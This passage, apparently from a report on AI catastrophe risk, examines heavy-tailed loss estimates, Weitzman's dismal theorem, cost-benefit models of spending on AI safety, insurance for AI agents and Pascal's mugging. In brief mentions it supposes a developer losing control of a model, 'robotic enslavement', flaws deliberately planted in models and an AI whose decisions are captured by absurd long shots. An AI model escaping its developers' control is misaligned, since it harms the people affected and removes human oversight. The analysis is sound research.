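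Real losses are finite because the money and lives that can be lost are limited. Chen and Wang still defend models with an infinite mean because these models often fit the data better. An analyst can cap the losses to make the mean finite, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then depend on the cap or even be misleading.

In their work on epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb estimated an exponent of about 0.6, which implies an infinite average, then capped deaths at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. Their method stretches the scale of deaths until the cap lies at infinity, fits a heavy tail to the stretched figures and converts the result back. The average epidemic in their data killed 4.9 million people, but the method gives an average of 7 million, because the record is too short to include the worst events possible under the fitted curve. For epidemics that kill more than about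 200,000 people, the average is 13.9 million in the data and 20.1 million by their method. By their formula, a cap a tenth as high would reduce the latter estimate to about 8 million, even though no epidemic in the data comes close to either cap.

The exponent's standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, and for some values in that range the average is finite without a cap. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) compares the power law with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal can also produce a few enormous epidemics among many small ones, but its average is always finite.

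Taken at face value, the AI panel's forecasts imply an even heavier tail. A Pareto curve that passes through 62 per cent at 50 deaths and 1 per cent at 820 million has an exponent of about 0.25. Extended to the whole world population, it gives a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction and about 62 million expected deaths, compared with the minimum of 8.2 million in the table. More than four fifths of the area under the curve lies beyond 820 million deaths, where the panel gave no forecast. Two points aren't enough to establish that the curve has this shape, so the 62 million is only an indication of how much the far tail could add.

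*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, advises against publishing a tail figure without a defensible distribution of losses behind it. It recommends a stress scenario instead, which is a description of a severe but plausible event, used to assess whether the organisation could withstand it. The scenario needs no probability, so it can't be used to calculate expected harm, but it also doesn't depend on an exponent that nobody can measure.

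### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The number of people who could die is limited, but that doesn't limit how much people would give up to prevent those deaths. In his 2009 paper on climate change, Weitzman measured harm by its effect on people's consumption, meaning everything they have to live on. He proved that, under certain conditions, the expected benefit of protecting future consumption has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

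The argument starts from the idea that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who has less. Relative risk aversion measures how steeply that worth rises as consumption falls, and Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value. At that value, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

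Weitzman then supposed that the growth of consumption over about two centuries follows a distribution, such as a bell curve, whose spread nobody knows. People have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations. Large spreads are unlikely, but the observations can't rule them out, and averaging over every possible spread turns the thin tail of a bell curve into a heavy one. As the fall in growth gets larger, its probability declines as a power law. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, which is faster than the probability declines, so the expected value of that unit is infinite.

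In Weitzman's model, vagueness about the tail makes the expected harm larger, because it leaves more room for extreme outcomes. Many people would instead give a vague probability less weight than a well-measured one. More data thin the tail, but disasters are too rare for any finite amount to thin it completely.

The theorem needs all of these assumptions:

- nobody knows the spread, and prior knowledge doesn't firmly rule out enormous values
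- people have only a finite amount of data
- people remain averse to risk however poor they become
- consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero

Weitzman got a finite answer by replacing the last assumption with a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from a figure like the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilisation. The answer then depends on that minimum, which nobody knows how to set. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a minimum of a hundredth of today's consumption makes an extra unit worth up to 10,000 times its present value, and a minimum of a thousandth makes it worth up to a million times. A one-in-a-million chance of falling to the minimum adds 0.01 to the average value of an extra unit in the first case and 1 in the second, where 1 is its value today.

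### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain situations. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (March 2009).

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes between tails that change the best policy and tails that leave no best policy. His example is a rule for how far from an earthquake fault people may build. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might mean keeping buildings 100 metres away. If planning for rarer earthquakes changes that distance but it eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, he calls it strong tail dominance, and no best rule exists. The dismal theorem describes strong tail dominance.

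He thought the assumption about near-zero consumption was unrealistic. It implies that a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was heavy enough to produce an infinite result. He studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. In his simplified version of the theorem, an exponent of 3 produces an infinite result only if relative risk aversion is at least 4, twice the value Weitzman used.

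This evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For falls of more than 70 per cent, Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, and he noted that overlapping periods in his data made the true error larger. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the result becomes infinite at an exponent of 1, which is less than two standard errors below his estimate. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A collapsing country can also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world collapsed.

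He also argued that ancient ice cores put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out the theorem's infinite result. Weitzman had already discussed such a limit in his original paper. He accepted that physics might limit the temperature, but argued that the damage at very high temperatures would still be too uncertain to bound in practice.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for AI is that the theorem leaves out policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they don't affect the choice between policies, however large the expected harm. A large expected harm shows that a problem is serious, but the case for a particular measure depends on how much of that harm it would prevent.

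Expected deaths from AI can't be infinite, because the population is finite. The panel's numbers fit Nordhaus's weak tail dominance, in which the tail accounts for most of a finite total. Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed more about Weitzman's theorem than about tails in general. Nordhaus found no case of strong tail dominance but wanted analysts to stay alert for one, and he listed "robotic enslavement" among other dangers to watch. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities.

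### Errors to look for

It is easy to count one disaster twice when categories overlap. Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent from AI and 15 per cent from any cause. The 15 per cent already includes AI, so the expected deaths are at least 123 million. Adding the two percentages would wrongly give 205 million. The two AI events in the main example also overlap, because a catastrophe that kills 820 million people meets the threshold of 50 as well. An analyst can avoid double counting by giving each event an upper limit as well as a lower one, so that every disaster falls into exactly one row.

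Another mistake is to use the most likely outcome as if it were the mean. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the most likely number of deaths from it is zero, but the expected number is at least 8.2 million. The median can also mislead. A planner who multiplied the number of epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's data by the median death toll would miss more than 98 per cent of the deaths.

An estimate of expected harm can also leave out the benefits of AI. *R-BED* includes them by subtracting the loss in a stated alternative without the system from the loss with it, so the result is negative if the system prevents more loss than it causes. The panel's next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, allows a rough comparison. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65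 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly.

If that gap opens steadily from 2030, rapid progress prevents about 11.5 million deaths from the three diseases by 2050. It also raises the expected deaths from an AI catastrophe by about 33 million, from 8.2 to 41 million. The prevented deaths would offset about a third of that increase. Both figures are too low, because the benefits leave out cancer, heart disease and poverty, and the harm is calculated from the smallest death toll that counts as a catastrophe.

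Benefits may have a heavy tail as well. Assuming rapid progress, the experts' median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5 per cent a year, but they gave a one in ten chance of 10 per cent or more. Chen and Wang cite evidence that financial returns from some technological innovations have exponents below 1, which implies an infinite average. An analyst who models the tail of the harms but uses a median for the benefits will therefore make AI look worse than the forecasts imply, and one who does the opposite will make it look better.

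## Working out what a reduction in risk is worth

The size of a risk doesn't settle what to do about it. In the imaginary town by the river, floods destroy two houses a year on average. A levee that halves the chance of a flood saves one of them, so if a house costs $300,000, the levee is worth up to $300,000 a year. In general:

net value of a measure = (probability without it − probability with it) × loss − cost

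Most of the loss in an AI catastrophe would be human lives, so the formula needs a monetary value for each life. It also needs the probability of catastrophe *with* the measure in place, which is much harder to estimate.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one death when it reduces small risks to many people. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This does not imply that any of them would accept certain death in exchange for that sum.

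Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure what a reduction in risk is worth. Economists can ask people what they would pay for it, or they can look at how much people spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of preventing one expected death was $11.8 million for 2021, in a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

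These studies usually deal with risks of about one in 10,000. The forecast risk of AI catastrophe is often at least a hundred times higher, and people can't keep paying the same amount for each unit of risk reduction as the risk grows. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's American GDP per person (about $85,000). That sum is large, but it buys protection for the decades a person has left, and spread over 20 years it comes to about 6 per cent of GDP a year.

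### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, began by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he argued that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

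The comparison is loose because the 0.3 per cent covers people who died despite the lost activity and doesn't measure how many deaths the 4 per cent prevented. Jones also saw little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. In earlier work with two colleagues, he had estimated that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

In his model, one person stands for the whole country and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. Extinction either happens or doesn't, once, after ten years, and future generations count for nothing. The risk starts at 1 per cent, and half of it can't be removed at any price. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the other half, and spending a second year's GDP removes half of what is left. If *Y* is the number of years' worth of GDP spent, then

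remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^Y

Jones chose these figures as plausible values and varied them widely. He had no data on how well such spending works.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
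| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

He then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent it was zero, because the risk was low, spending hardly reduced it, or both. If the other values stay at their baseline, lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent is enough to bring the best level of spending down to zero.

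These amounts look too high by the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 a person at the annual consumption of $56,000 that Jones uses. That spending cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

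If all ten years of cost were counted, the first dollar spent at the baseline would return about 42 cents, so the best level of spending would be zero. It would also be zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it would fall to about 3 per cent. By a rough recalculation, it would be zero in more than four in five of the simulated cases.

Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is higher or reducing it costs less. With his other baseline values unchanged, spending to reduce the risk is worthwhile only when the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent, the best amount to spend is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

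### A specific package of measures

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They estimate that a list of measures the US government could take over a decade against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion in total. That is about 0.14 per cent of GDP a year, roughly a hundredth of Jones's baseline.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they expect the package to cut the chance of one within the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world population is below nine billion, so if one happens, an American's chance of dying is at least five in nine. The cut therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

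Cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley discount by 7 per cent a year and assume that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, which reduces its value to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today. The package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to future generations and foreigners, so a government doesn't need an unusual moral theory to support it.

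Most of these assumptions are cautious. With a value of $11.8 million a life, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But Shulman and Thornley don't demonstrate the size of the reduction. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On the cautious assumptions, the costs exceed the benefits if the true figure is below about one in 1,600.

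Pandemics also account for most of the package, at some $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. To pay for itself, that part alone would need to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by only about one in 65,000, which is a much easier test, though it would still fail if the money achieved nothing.

The two analyses differ most in how much each dollar reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's package is nearly 30 times as effective per dollar. Both figures could be right, because the first measures a government takes are usually the cheapest, but neither is based on a measured effect.

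### When a society should not build the technology

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revision of a 2025 paper, ask whether a society should want it built. They imagine a planner who can have ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year, or can build AI that performs all human work better than people do. If the AI shares human aims, growth accelerates. If it doesn't, everyone dies at once. The highest risk worth accepting is

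tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without the AI ÷ welfare with safe AI)

The value of a reduction in risk depends greatly on how quickly extra consumption loses value (relative risk aversion, as in Weitzman's model). The table assumes growth of 30 per cent a year with safe AI and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
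| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% (misprinted in the paper's text as 0.0028%) |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When risk aversion is 1 or less, enough extra consumption can make up for almost anything. Above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, and people already near it have little to gain. Growiec and Prettner consider a value of 2 realistic. At that value, if the danger of extinction keeps rising as people consume more, the planner never builds the AI.

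The figure of 0.001 per cent also depends on how close people already are to the best possible life. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. The published results imply that *C* is about 47,000 today, so people already have 99.998 per cent of the best possible life, and growth can add almost nothing. That value of *C* also makes one year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones's $10 million for a person's whole remaining life is equal to about 180 years of consumption. If *C* were 10, the tolerable risk would be about 5.5 per cent.

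The model shows that two people who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about whether to build the technology, but it doesn't establish that a reasonable society would refuse a risk of one in 1,000.

### Whether anyone can achieve the reduction

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes a simpler argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he wrote in October, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety.

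The multiplication is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 5 per cent, the figure falls to about 410,000. Either figure would justify a large institute. But the argument assumes that mathematicians can reduce the risk, and the number of lives at stake is not evidence that they can. The same calculation would support any other project that was assumed to reduce the risk by the same amount.

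Nobody could observe the reduction directly either, because there is only one planet. Expert surveys won't help, because changing a question's wording can move the answers by far more than 0.1 points.

A funder can look instead for effects on one part of the problem. In Carlsmith's six-step estimate, lowering the probability at the third step, which concerns how hard safe systems are to build, from 40 to 39 per cent cuts the final risk by about 0.13 percentage points. Nobody can measure a one-point change in that step, but researchers can test whether a method finds flaws deliberately planted in a model or makes dangerous behaviour rarer. A funder would still have to judge how much those results matter for extinction, but would at least stop funding methods that failed the tests.

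Spending on safety might even raise the risk. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (an "oom" is a factor of ten) asks how much risk reduction Jones thought a dollar would buy, and says that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Safety research could, for example, make a model reliable enough to sell sooner. If a programme has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a cut of 0.02 points, a fifth of what its supporters claim.

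Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because engineers know what counts as success. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by hitting it with a spacecraft. Chevalier (2025) estimates in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, that American spending of about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

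Her estimate rests on a guess that the programme halved the risk, but it suggests that governments spend far less on rare disasters than their own value of a statistical life implies. Only 9 per cent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, so a lack of public support doesn't explain the low spending. Chevalier thinks one cause may be that countries can benefit from protection that others pay for. She expects this to be worse for AI, because a country that restrains its own developers gives up income while other countries continue development. And because the probability of an AI catastrophe is subjective, the public can't easily judge whether spending on the risk is adequate.

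### The costs of delay and other uses of the money

Slowing AI down would also lead to deaths. The expert panel's forecasts imply that rapid progress would prevent about 1.15 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050. If those benefits all arrived one year later, about 1.15 million more people would die by 2050. The delay would save that many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.014 percentage points. Including other diseases would raise the reduction needed.

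Longer lives can justify larger risks than higher incomes can. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model of Jones's, in which explosive growth outweighs the risk of extinction only if extra consumption loses its value slowly or people expect to live much longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. Someone who has 40 years left, would have 80 with safe AI and cares only about expected years of life would accept a risk of immediate death of up to 50 per cent. Few people would take that bet on behalf of their children, but a sick or elderly person might reasonably oppose a long pause in AI development for this reason.

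Some economists argue that faster development could reduce the total risk by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Whether a pause helps may depend on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a rapid rise in AI capabilities in which a pause gives safety researchers time but leaves people exposed to existing AI systems. In this model, a month's pause reduces risk most if it starts at the beginning, but increases risk if it starts after about month 16, because by then the existing systems are already dangerous and little later risk remains for new knowledge to prevent.

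If the pause moves computing power from general AI research to safety research, the first month is worth more than twice as much, but the turning point comes less than a month later. The paper notes that the pattern could reverse if stronger models made safety research much more productive. These dates come from one invented scenario and aren't a timetable.

Money spent on AI risk also can't be spent on health care. American researchers often judge medical treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley think this threshold is badly out of date and prefer at least $100,000. At $100,000, their package's minimum benefit is about $412 billion, only just above its maximum cost. At $50,000, the minimum benefit would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test unless it cut the risk by more than the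 minimum.

They reply that many of the individual measures would still pass. Assessing each measure separately is probably the right way to use the method, since a government can fund the cheap measures without the expensive ones.

### Why heavy tails make insurance expensive

Insurance premiums give another estimate of what a risk is worth, made by people who lose money if they get it wrong. A premium covers the expected loss, the insurer's costs and a return on the capital the insurer must hold in case claims exceed premiums. That return is a small part of the premium for ordinary risks, but it can be most of it for a catastrophe that hits many policyholders at once.

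Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It wants to be able to pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200, and its investors expect an 8 per cent annual return on the capital it holds.

| | Losses are independent | One fault hits every firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Extra capital needed | about $2.6 million | $990 million |
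| Premium per firm, before running costs | about $1,020 | about $8,900 |

The expected loss is the same in both columns, but the second premium is almost nine times higher, and signing up more firms wouldn't bring it down.

AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight, have some of the features in the second column. Trout and colleagues note in their July 2026 report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so one defect could cause thousands of claims at once. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete unaided is doubling about every four months.

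Insurance prices hardly reflect any of this yet, so a low premium is not evidence that the risk is low. More than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent coverage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

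Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit cover for AI agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, by 2030. To do so, insurers would have to share data on incidents, agree on safety standards and test customers' systems instead of waiting for claims. Many of the report's authors come from insurance companies and firms that would profit from such a market, so their optimism about cover deserves more caution than their account of the obstacles.

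If insurers wait for a disaster and then withdraw, losses could spread beyond the direct damage. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed property worth about $42 billion in today's money, but the total economic loss was about $150 billion. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Building projects stopped because banks required insurance for their loans, and airlines couldn't fly until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could similarly cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

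### Losses that no insurer can pay

Nuclear power faced this problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies refused to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The American solution, the Price-Anderson Act, now divides the losses from an accident into three layers. Private insurers pay the first $500 million or so. Reactor operators together pay the next $13 billion or so, which gives each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. The government takes responsibility for anything above that.

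Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI. They say the nuclear scheme drew private insurers into a market they would otherwise have avoided and has brought the government a modest net income. A government could also demand security measures and transparency in return for its backing. By contrast, they call the terrorism insurance programme set up after 2001 a straight subsidy, and it may have encouraged carelessness.

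A cap on liability has the same weakness, because a company has little financial reason to prevent losses it won't have to pay for. Suppose a developer's liability is capped at $13 billion, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $13 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but the company would reject it on financial grounds because it would cost more than the company expected to save.

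Abolishing the cap wouldn't solve this, since a bankrupt company can't pay either. One proposal would make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company can't. Another would raise the damages courts award after near misses, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did. Both would require courts or regulators to estimate the size of a disaster that hadn't happened.

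Investors could take on some of the tail risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay them high interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster occurs. If a bond pays 5 percentage points more than a safe investment, and investors would lose everything in the disaster, the price implies a yearly probability of at most about 5 per cent, and probably less, because investors want a reward for taking the risk. But outsiders know much less than developers about what the models can do, so this estimate might be badly wrong. It would also cover only the chance of reaching the bond's trigger, not how much worse the disaster could get.

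None of these prices can include the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Trout and colleagues think insurance could still reduce that risk indirectly. A developer that loses control of a model might cause a billion-dollar accident long before it causes anything worse, and an insurer that would have to pay for that accident would want to inspect the developer's controls before selling a policy.

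## Deciding whether a very small probability should count in full

In a calculation of expected harm, a one in a billion chance of killing a billion people counts the same as one certain death. This method suits an insurer who covers thousands of separate risks and can rely on the average. It is harder to defend for a single decision about a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, because money spent to change that outcome will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a probability should count in full, and every answer they have found has consequences that most people would find hard to accept.

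### Pascal's mugging

The problem got its name from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post in which a stranger demands five dollars. He threatens to use magic powers otherwise to create and kill a number of people too large for anyone to write out in full. He is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that the expected deaths are still enormous.

In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal values the money in it as much as one happy day. He turns down ordinary offers to repay him many times over, because the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion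 happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may have been to give every promise the same probability. If his probability had kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger could never have made a big enough offer. But Yudkowsky argued that probabilities don't fall that fast under one standard way of assigning them. This method, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. Changing 10^100 to 10^1000 adds one character, or about eight binary digits. That makes the hypothesis roughly 256 times less likely but the number 10^900 times larger.

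Yudkowsky worried that absurd possibilities could come to dominate the decisions of an AI that reasoned this way. The objection that paying the mugger could just as easily cause the deaths works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. Any difference in their probabilities, multiplied by so many deaths, would outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution that satisfied him.

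### The devil's trades

In this debate, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than any sure good if the prize is big enough. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares two charities. One would certainly save a thousand lives. The other has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, which is a billion lives on average. Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no limit on the value of extra lives has to choose the second charity, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

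*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism has an unwelcome consequence. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to swap the person's ticket for another, each time with ten times as many years and a probability of success 0.1 per cent lower.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
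|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good, but someone who accepts them all has given up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. The argument's first premise is that a large enough gain always makes up for a tiny loss of probability. The second is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first, a view called fanaticism.

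Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up a premise. Refusing to trade at some point means that no prize, however large, could make up for a further 0.1 per cent drop in the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Giving up transitivity means that every trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first. But a person with such preferences would pay a little for each trade, then pay again to get the first ticket back, and could repeat this until they had no money left.

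Accepting fanaticism has drawbacks too. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite life must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve it instead of building a utopia, and they would keep looking unless they were completely certain of failure.

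### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He first questions the intuition against it. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These studies are good evidence that people ignore some probabilities they shouldn't, but much weaker evidence that they shouldn't ignore one in 10¹⁰⁰, a probability at which Wilkinson would still take the bet.

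His strongest argument involves the Indus Valley, the site of a Bronze Age civilisation that historians know little about. Suppose a woman rejects fanaticism and thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving one life for certain. She wants the world to contain as much good as possible in total, including in the past, but she doesn't know how much happiness and misery there was in the Indus Valley.

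If a decision-maker's uncertainty about the total value in the world is wide enough and has heavy enough tails, saving one life hardly changes the probability that the total exceeds any given level. A one in a billion chance of saving a vast number of lives raises that probability by more, whatever the level. An option that is more likely to exceed each level is surely better, so she has to prefer the long shot. But she also knows that if archaeologists told her exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, she would stop preferring it, whatever they had found.

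In this example, the uncertainty has to be equivalent to at least a billion lives. Doubt about how many other planets are inhabited might be enough, though doubt about a single ancient civilisation probably isn't. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that this kind of uncertainty is wide enough for odds down to at least one in a billion.

Fanatics face a very similar problem, though. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a one in two chance of winning 2 units of value, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a person with two separate tickets for this gamble who learned the result of the second would want to swap it for the unused first ticket, whatever the result was, even though the two tickets were equally good beforehand.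 Russell (2021) goes further, arguing in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principle behind the Indus Valley argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. The Indus Valley argument is therefore a reason for critics of fanaticism to doubt their own view, but it doesn't clearly favour Wilkinson's.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

The most direct way to avoid paying the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues partly that people live only once, so nobody makes enough decisions for the results of one-in-a-quadrillion bets to average out.

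Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of many people, so a policy of taking long shots can do good overall even if it fails for nearly everyone who follows it. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao makes the related argument that all but the most risk-averse people would want every choice in a long series to maximize expected value. These replies work well for thousands of unrelated bets but less well for human extinction, which can happen only once and would end the series.

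A more basic problem with a cutoff is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely someone describes it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable cutoff, so a person who listed them separately would ignore the whole offer.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, made up of 1,000 scenarios with a probability of one in 200,000 each. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, an analyst who assesses the scenarios one at a time will conclude that there is no risk, while one who adds them up first will count all of it. Dividing the risk by time has the same effect, since a 10 per cent risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about one in 260,000 a day, which is also below the cutoff.

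Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists other problems with ignoring probabilities below a cutoff. A person who does this will see no difference between a small risk and a much smaller one, or between a bad outcome and a far worse one, when both are that improbable. A safety engineer who applied this rule would have no reason to reduce a risk further once it was just below the cutoff.

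Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and almost ignores a small slice of probability at each end. This gives the same answer however finely someone divides the outcomes. But creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cutoff would then be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of this kind either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

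### Limiting value or giving bad outcomes more weight

Another solution is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. If no prize is worth more than 1,000 times a sure good, a chance below one in 1,000 of winning any prize can never outweigh that good. A person could then turn down the mugger's offer without ignoring a probability. In the devil's trades, a person would stop trading once the years on offer were worth nearly as much as any number of years could be.

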